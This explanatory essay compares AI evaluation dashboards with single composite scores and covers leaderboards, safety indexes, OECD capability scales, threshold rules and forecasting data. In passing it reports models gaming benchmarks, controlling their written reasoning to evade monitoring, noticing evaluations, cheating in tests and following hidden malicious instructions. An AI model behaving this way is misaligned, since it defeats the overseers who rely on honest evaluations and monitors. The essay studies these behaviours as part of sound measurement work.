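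Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions designed to resemble the leaderboard's. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The result still shows that a model can improve a lot on one test without improving much elsewhere.

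Google says, in a passage thezvi quotes, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. This removes the direct pressure on a model to evade the monitors, but some pressure can return through the choice of which version to release. If a company trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it has selected for few alarms, much as companies on Chatbot Arena select for high scores. To keep a measure unrewarded, a company therefore has to leave it out of both training and the choice between versions, or at least limit how often it uses the measure to choose.

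Tests that appear after a model's release avoid this problem, because the developer couldn't have prepared for them. Cheng notes that a later benchmark, CoTControl, showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, an ability that could help a model evade monitoring. Nobody had known this when Google released the model. However, these tests come too late to affect the release decision.

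Undisclosed tests can come earlier, but outsiders can't check them, and a company that runs its own can withhold bad results. An independent evaluator could keep the questions private and commit in advance to publishing the scores. But METR argues that a normal pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading a company's monitors, because determining this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had some access to nonpublic information, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication.

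## How do dashboards present separate dimensions?

Most publishers that report capability and safety separately still average several tests within each dimension and show the results side by side, so they have to decide how far to combine scores. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, reports three averages for each model. The OECD rates AI as a whole on nine scales and does not average them.

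### Three leaderboards

The Center for AI Safety launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025. The dashboard ranks models on three leaderboards, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The text index averages five tests of coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text adventure games. The vision index also averages five tests, including navigation, intuitive physics and puzzles. The Risk Index averages six tests of dangerous behavior on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center runs all the tests itself, so differences in how companies test their own models don't affect the rankings.

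These were the places of the two newest models at launch.

| Model | Text | Vision | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1st | 1st | 9th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2nd | 2nd | 1st, with 33.6 |

A total of the three indexes could have put either Claude or Gemini ahead, depending on how much weight risk was given. With separate indexes, a reader can see that choosing Gemini meant accepting a worse risk score for somewhat more capability. The rankings don't show how much worse, though, because Gemini, in ninth place, could be two or twenty points behind Claude. Both companies have since released several newer models, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

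The dashboard also tracks three industry-wide milestones: progress towards AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, the share of paid freelance projects that AI agents can complete, and how often drivers have to take over from Tesla's self-driving software. Keeping these apart from the leaderboards is sensible because someone choosing a model needs different information from someone forecasting automation.

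### Six tests in one Risk Index

The table lists the tests in the Risk Index, with scores for two invented models, L and M.

| Test | What it measures | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | usefulness for biology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses | 5 | 80 |
| Agent Red Teaming | vulnerability to jailbreaks | 30 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | overconfidence on hard academic questions | 75 | 20 |
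| MASK | giving deliberately false answers under pressure | 40 | 30 |
| MACHIAVELLI | strategic deception in text-based scenarios | 25 | 20 |
| TextQuests Harm | deliberately harmful actions in text adventure games | 25 | 20 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 33.3 |

L is badly overconfident but gives almost no help with dangerous questions about viruses, while M answers most of them. Both get the same Risk Index, so averaging within the index hides their differences, just as a single overall score would. Because the tests are weighted equally, conduct in text-based games, which two of them measure, also counts twice as much as help with dangerous biology.

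The problem is milder here than in a total of capability and safety. Nearly everyone wants a low score on all six tests, so the center only has to decide how bad each fault is. But a capability index can be defended on the grounds that one underlying trait produces all its scores, and there is little reason to think that is true of these six. Ren and colleagues found that safety tests of this kind relate to capability in quite different ways. The virology score is ambiguous even by itself, since a model can score low by refusing or by not knowing the answer.

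The average also affects how people describe the models. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model based on its average of 33.6. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic's own audit found the model somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks, inclined towards dishonesty, and inclined to notice when it was being evaluated. Noticing an evaluation could lower the model's scores on several of the six tests without making it any safer in ordinary use.

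One option is to give each dimension its own index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports separate Risk Indexes for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In one year, the highest value so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biological risks. A reader who works on biosecurity can use the biological figure directly.

Another approach is to include fewer kinds of harm in the index. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index, published on December 1, that combines five evaluations of how models respond to requests. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. Each model's score combines the share of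 harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first.

The formula determines how well such a score handles a model that refuses everything. If an arithmetic mean puts two thirds of the weight on refusals, for example, that model would get 67 out of 100, and a model that refused nothing would get 33. A harmonic mean would give both of them zero.

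Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index instead of adding them together, with each model as a point on the chart. Readers can see which models are ahead on both, and nobody has to decide how many points of intelligence a point of safety is worth. But the safety axis covers less than its name suggests, because the index measures refusals. It wouldn't detect a model that does harm while carrying out a harmless request, even though the launch article mentions recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects.

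### Nine scales and no total

The OECD started from human abilities instead. Its AI Capability Indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings for November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Systems that earned the rating |
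|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | symbolic systems, which apply explicit logical rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | large language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | large language models |
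| Vision | 3 | the best computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots and industrial automation |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The core group used test results where they existed and expert judgment elsewhere.

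The scales' main strength is that every level has a written description. On the manipulation scale, typical tasks include putting toy blocks in a container at level 2, setting a table at level 3, unloading a dishwasher at level 4 and helping someone get dressed at level 5. A reader with no technical knowledge can picture the differences between these tasks, but can't picture what a Risk Index of 33.6 means. The OECD also expects the scales to last longer than benchmarks, because human abilities change little while benchmarks saturate.

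Adding the nine ratings would be misleading because the steps have no common size. Going from 2 to 3 in vision may be much easier than going from 2 to 3 in social interaction, so a total of 22 out of a possible 45 does not show that AI was about halfway to human ability. All nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts described what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of the scales and what remained at the upper ones, which left little room for other ratings.

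#### One rating can cover very different systems

Even without a total score, strengths can offset weaknesses within a scale, because each scale covers several abilities. The language scale, for example, has six parts, including reasoning, learning and the number of languages. A system gets a level if it reliably has most of what that level describes. Language models got level 3 despite weak reasoning and a tendency to invent facts, so the experts in effect let strengths make up for these weaknesses, without a formula that anyone could check. GPT-4o and AIBO both got level 2 for social interaction despite having nearly opposite strengths. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is much worse at solving social problems.

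Each rating also describes the best that any system can do on that scale. Different systems performed best on different scales, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* notes that language models reached only level 1 for problem solving. The nine ratings therefore don't describe any one system. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence. Nine specialised systems could in principle each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being general, so the mark makes sense only if a single system has to meet it.

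#### How firm and how old are the ratings?

The evidence behind the ratings varies a lot. For vision, the OECD describes a sample of 120 applications. Half performed at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark, and for manipulation the experts found no benchmarks that properly covered the two highest levels. The metacognition rating also differs between chapters of the report. The overview gives level 2, while the detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3.

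The ratings are also two years old. They leave out o3 and DeepSeek's R1, early reasoning models that the OECD postponed to the next edition, and everything released since. If the best models have kept up their recent pace on Epoch AI's capability index, they have gained about 28 points since the ratings, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but in June its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure based on the scales and no new ratings. In 2025 the OECD wrote that AI was still well behind humans on all nine scales, which readers today could easily mistake for a current assessment.

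By contrast, the Center for AI Safety had results for Claude Opus 4.5 around the time of its release. Running a fixed set of tests is much faster than convening experts, but the numbers mean less to most people. A forecaster could use both kinds of dashboard, with the tests showing recent changes and the scales showing what those changes mean in practice.

### What a reader needs beside each figure

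Most misreadings of a dashboard come from missing context, including basics such as whether a high number is good or bad. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard needs a note on this for each index, because a high number is good on two of its three indexes and bad on the other. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives this note for each of its 17 benchmarks, along with the unit and the number of models tested.

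The unit can matter more than the number. Gray Swan reports a 2.9% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. For malicious instructions hidden in content that a model reads, the figure for Gemini 4 Argon is 2.3%, but that is the chance of success within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If 15 attempts on Astra were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

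$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^{15} \approx 0.36$$

or 36%. The two tests concern different dangers, so this doesn't make Argon the safer model. It does show that 2.9% and 2.3% aren't similar results.

A figure also needs a baseline, such as an earlier version of the model or human performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that whether a model counts as "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on which people took it. A model that beats volunteers recruited online may still do worse than professionals. The OECD acknowledges that its own scales compare AI sometimes with average performance and sometimes with that of experts. Readers can interpret "above the human baseline" only if the dashboard says who the humans were.

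A dashboard should also show the testing conditions and the source of its scores. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This reasonably approximates what a determined attacker would do, but the score doesn't predict how an open model will behave in a product that adds its own filters. Artificial Analysis consulted partners such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop models, about which harms to cover. Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its test of hidden instructions shows no sign of favoritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable model, at 94.3%.

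Missing results are easy to overlook when a page looks full. In early December 2026, Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and it had tested 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on cheating. The short summaries of Astra and Hydrogen each show three results, but only the cheating rate appears in both (0.8% for Astra and 18.6% for Hydrogen). A dashboard should mark untested cells as untested, because a reader who takes a blank for zero would read it as a perfect score.

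To see how much difference context makes, suppose a dashboard has this entry for system B:

> Jailbreak resistance: 4%

This could mean that B resists only 4% of attacks, which would be terrible, or that only 4% of attacks succeed. A fuller entry might look like this.

| | System B, attacks with jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Result | 4% of attempts succeeded (16 of 400); lower is better |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval 2.5% to 6.4%, from the number of attempts alone |
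| Baselines | B's previous version 9% (36 of 400); median of 12 rival systems 5% |
| Date and version | B version 2.1, tested October 3, 2026, with the developer's filters on |
| Source | an independent laboratory; the developer provided free access |
| Missing data | no tests in languages other than English; three rivals not yet tested |
| What it leaves out | repeated attempts by the same attacker, and harm that B does without an attack |

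The reader can now see that B has probably improved, because the old version's 95% interval, 6.6% to 12.2%, doesn't overlap with the new version's. But the median rival's 5% is well within the new version's interval, so B may not be any safer than its competitors. The entry is far longer than the original, though, and a dashboard with 17 measures would need 17 such entries for every system.

### The case for a single number

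Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi gave the best-known argument for dashboards in 2009, in the report of a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. They pointed out that a gauge adding a car's speed to its remaining fuel would not help the driver. The driver needs separate readings to know whether to slow down or refuel.

Showing dimensions separately works less well when a dashboard has dozens of them. If Gray Swan ran all 17 benchmarks on all 78 models it covers, readers would face 1,326 results. Most would look at only a few, and their impression can depend on which ones they see. A reader would think well of Google after seeing only Gemini 4 Argon's result on hidden instructions, but not after seeing only that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

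Sen had earlier described a strong argument for using a single number. In the *Human Development Report* of 1999, he recalled how Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who created the reports, persuaded him that the United Nations needed the Human Development Index. Sen had doubted that one number could capture anything as complex as human development. Haq replied that people would look respectfully at tables of separate figures but go back to gross national product when they wanted a summary, and that only another single number could compete with it. Sen came to agree, because the crude index attracted readers to the detailed tables behind it.

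If buyers and journalists rank AI models by a single capability score, they may give little attention to 17 separate safety results. In that case, Haq's argument supports a single safety score, but not a total of capability and safety. Human development was competing with national income for attention, and a safety index could compete with a capability index in the same way. Artificial Analysis' chart of safety against intelligence does roughly this, though it involves some averaging within each measure.

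The closest experiments on how people read such displays come from other fields. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Ellen Peters and colleagues asked people to compare hospitals. Those who got less information understood it better and were more likely to choose a good hospital. In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (2018), Manon Egnell and colleagues tested five food labels with about 12,000 people in twelve countries. Participants ranked products by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one. Nutri-Score, which gives each product a single letter, improved their rankings most, followed by a label with separate colors for fat, sugar and salt.

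These results are good evidence that a summary helps people who want an overall ranking. The food experiment somewhat favored the single letter because the task was to rank products by overall quality, which a summary label already does. Someone who has to avoid salt would learn more from the separate colors. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions in an email would learn more from a separate score for that behavior.

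A single score can also be reported inaccurately. The AFP story on the AI Safety Index, as published by NDTV, ranks DeepSeek fifth in one paragraph and next to last in another, although the index has only one overall ranking. eWeek explained that the overall grade was useful for comparing how vendors govern AI, not for choosing a product. A similar explanation would be worth printing beside any total.

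Research also sometimes needs a single scale. Gringras and Salahshoor could not have compared thousands of papers on a full profile of abilities, though they concede that any single index loses the detail of such a profile. They repeated their main tests with Chatbot Arena scores and with Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the effects were in the same direction. Such a check takes little effort and shows whether a conclusion depends on one publisher's choice of benchmarks.

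Publishing measures separately doesn't stop anyone from adding them up later, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) did with the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks. The OECD has also returned to totals. It now publishes the OECD.AI Index, a composite of countries' AI capabilities, and has turned its nine scales into a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI (OECD, 2026).

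*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the level each occupation requires on each scale with the level AI has reached. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the overall gap ranges across major occupational groups from 0.8 for office and administrative work to 6.4 for community and social services. The gap on one scale can't exceed four levels, so 6.4 must combine gaps on more than one scale. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the figure a "total gap index" and stresses that it measures potential exposure and doesn't predict job losses.

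This total can help a government with limited time decide where to look first, but it is less useful for deciding what to do there. If the index adds the gaps, a total of 3 could belong to a job that needs social skills three levels beyond current AI, or to one that needs language, vision and manipulation each one level beyond it. If AI advanced one level in language, the first job's total would stay at 3 and the second's would fall to 2. The OECD itself notes that language and reasoning systems threaten some occupations while robots and machine vision threaten others, and workers leaving a data entry job need different retraining from workers leaving a warehouse.

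## How can forecasts and decisions use several dimensions without a total?

Suppose a hospital must choose between system A, with 90 for capability and 30 for safety, and system B, with 60 for both. If it picks A, it gives up 30 points of safety for 30 of capability, so it values a capability point at least as highly as a safety point. It has made this trade whether or not anyone calculated a total. Defenders of composites conclude that refusing to publish a total hides the weights without removing them.

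Hidden weights can do damage when an organisation makes many choices. Suppose one department gives up 10 points of capability to gain 5 of safety, while another gives up 10 points of safety to gain 5 of capability. If the points mean the same in both departments, the organisation has lost 5 points on each dimension. The first trade makes sense only if a safety point is worth at least two capability points, and the second only if it is worth at most half of one, so applying the same weights in both departments would have ruled out at least one of the trades.

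The usual answer is that the people accountable for a decision should set its weights. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, point out that two people can accept the same forecast and still reach different conclusions. A government official and a venture capitalist, for example, may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently, in which case no single set of published weights would suit both.

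This reply works well for the hospital, which knows how it will use the system and has to answer to its patients. It works less well for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because many of the people at risk have no say in the decision. In that case, a regulator or someone else who answers to those people would have to set at least some of the terms. The reply also fails if nobody writes the trade-off down, because others then can't dispute it. A hospital could record, for example, that "we accepted 30 fewer points of safety for 30 more of capability, because staff check every answer." The objection is correct that decisions involve trade-offs, but that doesn't mean a publisher should fix one trade-off for every reader. Many decisions also don't need exact weights.

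### Pareto comparison

A *Pareto comparison* ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It requires agreement on which direction is better for each dimension, but no weights or common scale. It ranks none of A, B and C above another, because each gain in capability comes with a loss in safety. But system E scores 50 on both dimensions and B does better on both, so the hospital can drop E from its list before anyone discusses weights.

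The method settles fewer comparisons as the number of dimensions grows. If $d$ dimensions are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two systems beats the other on all of them is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

If two systems were equally likely to win on each dimension and the dimensions were independent, the chance that one system would win on all of them would be 50% for two dimensions, about 3% for six, and 1 in 65,536 for the 17 measures of Gray Swan's tracker. Real measures correlate, so the true figures are higher, but most pairs of systems will still be unranked on a long dashboard. A company whose model loses on every existing measure can also avoid being ranked lower by adding a measure on which it wins. A half-point lead may be noise, so a careful buyer would count a system as better on a dimension only if the gap exceeds the measurement error.

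### Rankings that hold across a range of weights

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on upper and lower limits, as in Seth and McGillivray's test of progress on the Human Development Index. A group can then publish only the comparisons that come out the same way at both limits. The table applies this rule to systems P to T, this time using their original scores on a fixed scale. The group has agreed to give capability between 30% and 50% of the weight.

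| System | Capability | Safety | Total, 30% on capability | Total, 50% on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 60 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| T | 100 | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Q | 70 | 65 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| P | 80 | 50 | 59 | 65 |
| S | 65 | 40 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

Nine of the ten possible comparisons hold at both ends. Only R and T change places, when capability's weight passes one third. The group can therefore publish a ranking with R and T together at the top, followed by Q, P and S. To order R and T, it only has to agree on whether capability deserves more than a third of the weight.

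A wider range of weights settles fewer comparisons. If capability could have anywhere from 20% to 80% of the weight, six of the ten comparisons would hold. If any weights were allowed, only the four that a Pareto comparison settles would hold. Someone who had already seen the scores could narrow the range until a favorite won, so the group should agree on the range before looking at the results.

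### Threshold rules

A threshold rule requires a stated safeguard once a system reaches a stated capability. If $c$ is the capability score and $s$ the safeguard score, the rule allows release only when

$$c < c^* \quad \text{or} \quad s \ge s^*$$

where $c^*$ and $s^*$ are limits that somebody has set in advance. With limits of 80 for capability and 50 for safeguards, A fails while B and C pass. More capability would not help A, although in a weighted sum it would.

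The safety frameworks of leading AI developers follow this pattern. According to Sarma and colleagues, the frameworks call for stronger protection when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, even if the model is not on sale. The reasoning is that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, because someone could steal or misuse it. Sarma and colleagues would use other triggers for other policies. Support for displaced workers could depend on observed job losses and wages, while research funding should continue regardless of the forecasts.

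A rule of this kind has to name a capability, a test for it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready. The test can be the hard part. In May 2025, under an earlier version of its framework, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons-related help, though it hadn't established that it had. The consequence can also weaken over time, as it did when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

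Thresholds contain value judgments too. Under the example rule, safeguards count for nothing below a score of 80, and at 80 or above no amount of capability can make up for missing ones. A developer whose model scores 81 could comply by improving its safeguards or by lowering the test score to 79. Few people would think two points make such a difference to the danger. A builder can soften the jump by using several tiers with gradually stricter requirements. Thresholds are easier to state and debate than a weighted sum, and anyone can check afterwards whether the developer kept to them.

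### Joint and conditional forecasts

Forecasters who treat capability and safety separately can still lose information. Suppose one estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, and a 40% chance that adequate safeguards for such a system exist by then. The probability of the most worrying outcome, in which the capability arrives without the safeguards, could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how the two events are related.

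A *joint forecast* gives a probability for each combination. These invented figures are consistent with the 60% and the 40%.

| | Safeguards ready | Safeguards not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability reached | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Capability not reached | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The worrying outcome, in which the capability arrives before the safeguards, has a probability of 30%. A forecast of an equally weighted composite would not distinguish it from the harmless outcome, in which the safeguards arrive first, because the composite would have the same middling value in both.

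A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one thing if another happens. In the table, safeguards have a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being ready if the capability arrives, and a 10/40, or 25%, chance if it doesn't. This forecaster evidently thinks that whatever speeds up capability also speeds up safeguards. Someone who expected them to compete for the same staff and computing power would give safeguards the higher chance if the capability doesn't arrive.

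Forecasts can also be conditional on actions. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast differs under different policies. If doubling the budget for safeguards raised the chance that they are ready when the capability arrives from 50% to 70%, the probability of the worrying outcome would fall from 30% to 18%, and a funder could compare that reduction with the cost.

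Such forecasts are easy to misread, though. Companies that double their safeguards budget may also be more careful in other ways, so some of the 20 points could come from that care rather than the money. The forecasts are also harder to score, because a forecast about what follows a doubled budget can't be checked if no company doubles its budget.

### Seven systems out of 62

To estimate how two quantities are related, a forecaster needs systems with measurements of both. These are scarce, even for training compute and METR time horizons, two of the most widely used measures in AI forecasting. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to predict AI milestones but audited the public data instead, because they didn't support the calculation. The audit covers 62 models up to August 12, 2026, and checks which have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

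| Models | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The gaps in the compute data follow a pattern because developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their compute. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample has an estimate, so any relationship between compute and time horizon is based on seven closed models from earlier years. It would therefore be a mistake for a forecaster to fill the gaps as if they were random.

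The measurements also come from very few places. Of 71 quantitative events, which were mostly benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) came from one programme, METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa calculates the effective number of sources as

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of events from source $i$. Four equal sources would give 4. The actual figure is 1.85, even though 16 sources contributed at least one event. Averaging METR's 52 results reduces the random error in each, but if its tasks favor a certain kind of model, all 52 share the fault.

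Some of this concentration comes from the audit's design. Costa chose models partly because they had the records needed for the compute analysis, and the outcome studied was METR's time horizon, so a broader collection would probably give METR a smaller share. Costa describes the 62 models as an audit sample, not a census, and doesn't fault METR, whose thorough documentation made the audit possible. Companies may hold much fuller data privately. The figure of seven matters more than the 73.2%, because adding models wouldn't help unless somebody had measured both quantities on them.

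Changes to a test can also distort forecasts. METR has measured seven models with both the old and new versions of its time horizon test. Costa finds that the new results rise 1.206 times as steeply as the old ones on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A 32-fold improvement on the old version would appear as about a 65-fold improvement on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjusting them would mistake part of the effect of changing the test for faster progress. Seven models are too few to measure the adjustment well. Reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, if the results were as noisy as those Costa examined.

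These problems affect every forecast that uses the data, summed or not. A composite can hide them, because its builder has to fill or skip the gaps before publishing a number. A dashboard can show the gaps but doesn't supply the missing measurements. Five columns that all draw on METR's tasks also aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Costa also argues against averaging the available kinds of evidence into one score, because they are good for different things. Votes on chatbot answers go back years but depend heavily on how people collect them. Field experiments at companies are realistic, but it is hard to attribute their results to one model.

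Costa proposes publishing more information with each forecast: what exactly it predicts, which version of which test it uses, how the model was set up, how many systems support the claimed relationship, how far the sources depend on one another, and how the method performed on past data. Reporting all of this for every forecast would be a lot of work, but stating the number of systems behind a trend line takes only a few words.

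### What economic forecasters do

Composites are routine in economics, and one has a record long enough to judge. The Leading Economic Index, published by the business research group The Conference Board, combines ten monthly indicators that tend to turn before the US economy does, such as building permits, share prices and new orders. It adds different kinds of measures, as an AI index would, but unlike a total of capability and safety, it has a single target, the business cycle, so later events show whether it worked.

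#### How the index works

The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* sets out the method. For most components, the calculation starts with the percentage change since the previous month. Each component then gets a weight that is larger the less it normally fluctuates:

$$w_i = \frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

Here $v_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$'s monthly changes. The index's growth for the month is the sum of the weighted changes plus a small constant that aligns its long-run trend with that of an index of current activity.

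The weights are chosen to give each component about the same typical effect on the total, so they don't express importance. The Conference Board (2025) lists a weight of 0.2464 for weekly hours in manufacturing and 0.0142 for new unemployment claims. A 1% rise in factory hours therefore adds about as much as a 17% fall in claims. This ratio is only meant to keep the most erratic series from dominating the total, and it would be hard to defend as a value judgment.

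In 2012 the Conference Board also replaced three of the index's ten components, adjusted a fourth, and recalculated the index's history. The Board expected the new version to predict better, partly because it did well around the 2008–2009 recession. That is weak evidence, because the people choosing the components already knew about that recession.

#### Its record up to 2000

According to an old rule of thumb, three monthly falls in a row signal a recession. The Conference Board's *BCI Handbook* tests this on the years from 1959 to 1999. The rule gave thirteen signals outside recessions (the text says twelve, but the table lists thirteen):

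- four came one to three months before a recession
- three came four to twelve months before one
- two began in the same month as the recession
- four came during expansions, with no recession in the following year

Requiring a fourth month of decline removed two of the false alarms, but also three of the four signals that had come shortly before a recession.

The Conference Board therefore recommends considering together how long a fall in the index lasts, how deep it is, and how many components share it. Under one version of the rule, the index signals a recession if it has fallen at an annual rate of more than 3.5% over six months and more than half of its components are declining. This rule signaled all six recessions between 1960 and 2000, with one clear false alarm and two borderline ones. It gave an average of five and a half months' warning, but in 1981 and 1990 the signal came only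 as the downturn began. The Conference Board derived the rule from the same history, so it would probably do less well afterwards.

Independent evidence is moderately favorable. *Macroeconomic forecasting with real-time data* tested the index using only the figures available at the time of each forecast, and reports that it helped to predict industrial production, which earlier researchers had doubted. A statistical method that estimated its own weights from the ten indicators did slightly better.

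#### The recession that didn't come

In September 2022 the Conference Board (2022) reported a sixth straight monthly fall in its Leading Economic Index (LEI), "potentially signaling a recession". In October it called a recession increasingly likely before the end of the year, and in November it said the economy was possibly already in one. Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, still described the index as a reliable guide and expected the downturn to begin around the turn of the year. Nine months later, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) again predicted a brief, mild contraction.

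No recession came, and the most recent one on the Conference Board's charts in September 2025 was still that of early 2020. Other well-known signals had also failed. Fortune's *How did so many economists get the recession signals wrong?* (2024) cites Ryan Boyle, chief US economist at the bank Northern Trust, who noted that output shrank for two consecutive quarters in early 2022, which is the textbook definition of a recession.

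The Conference Board withdrew its signal in February 2024 because of changes in the components. Someone who followed only the total would have had no reason to change their mind, since it was still falling, by 0.4% in January and 3.0% over six months. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) explains that six of the ten components had made positive contributions over those six months, for the first time in two years, so the fall no longer counted as widespread. The threshold for depth was −4.4% by then.

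The total and its components diverged again two years later, when the index fell 1.3% in the six months to January although seven of its ten components rose (Conference Board, 2026). Part of the reason is the trend adjustment of −0.0858 percentage points a month, which lowers the index by about 0.5% every six months even if the components contribute nothing. The index had also kept falling through 2025, while the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter (Conference Board, 2026). The latest reading is roughly flat, with a rise of 0.1% between April and October 2026 (RTTNews, *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits*, 2026).

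One long false alarm shows that even a composite with a clear target, monthly data and a record going back to 1959 can mislead its own publisher for more than a year, though it doesn't make the index useless. The committee that officially dates US recessions looks at many measures and makes a judgment instead of relying on a formula. The *BCI Handbook* quotes the committee's chair, the economist Robert Hall, as saying that any single measure is sure to run into special problems just when they matter most.

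For AI, only an index of capability comes close to meeting these conditions. Epoch AI's capability index has a few years of readings and can be checked against outside measures. For a combined index of capability and safety, there is no event like a recession that could show whether the weights were right.

### From leading indicators to action

Sarma and colleagues call for a set of leading indicators for AI, similar to the one economists use but without adding them up. They think annual reports would be too slow if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s, and they want monitors to follow several signals in real time, such as time horizons, results on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They expect more from comparing imperfect signals than from any definitive metric. Costa's audit shows that signals can confirm one another only if they come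 from different sources.

A set of indicators doesn't determine when to act. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) criticize Chan and colleagues' proposed metrics for tracking automated AI research because nobody has said what value would mean excessive risk. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish similar figures, but neither has said at what level it would limit its work.

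Sarma and colleagues suggest some triggers. For example, planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Whether this has happened depends on what "substantially automate" means. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it does most of a task while a person supervises, and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Anthropic is about halfway to the trigger if AI has to lead the work, but has already passed it if collaboration counts.

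Some researchers doubt that better wording can fix this. In a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but one respondent warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the risk people worry about.

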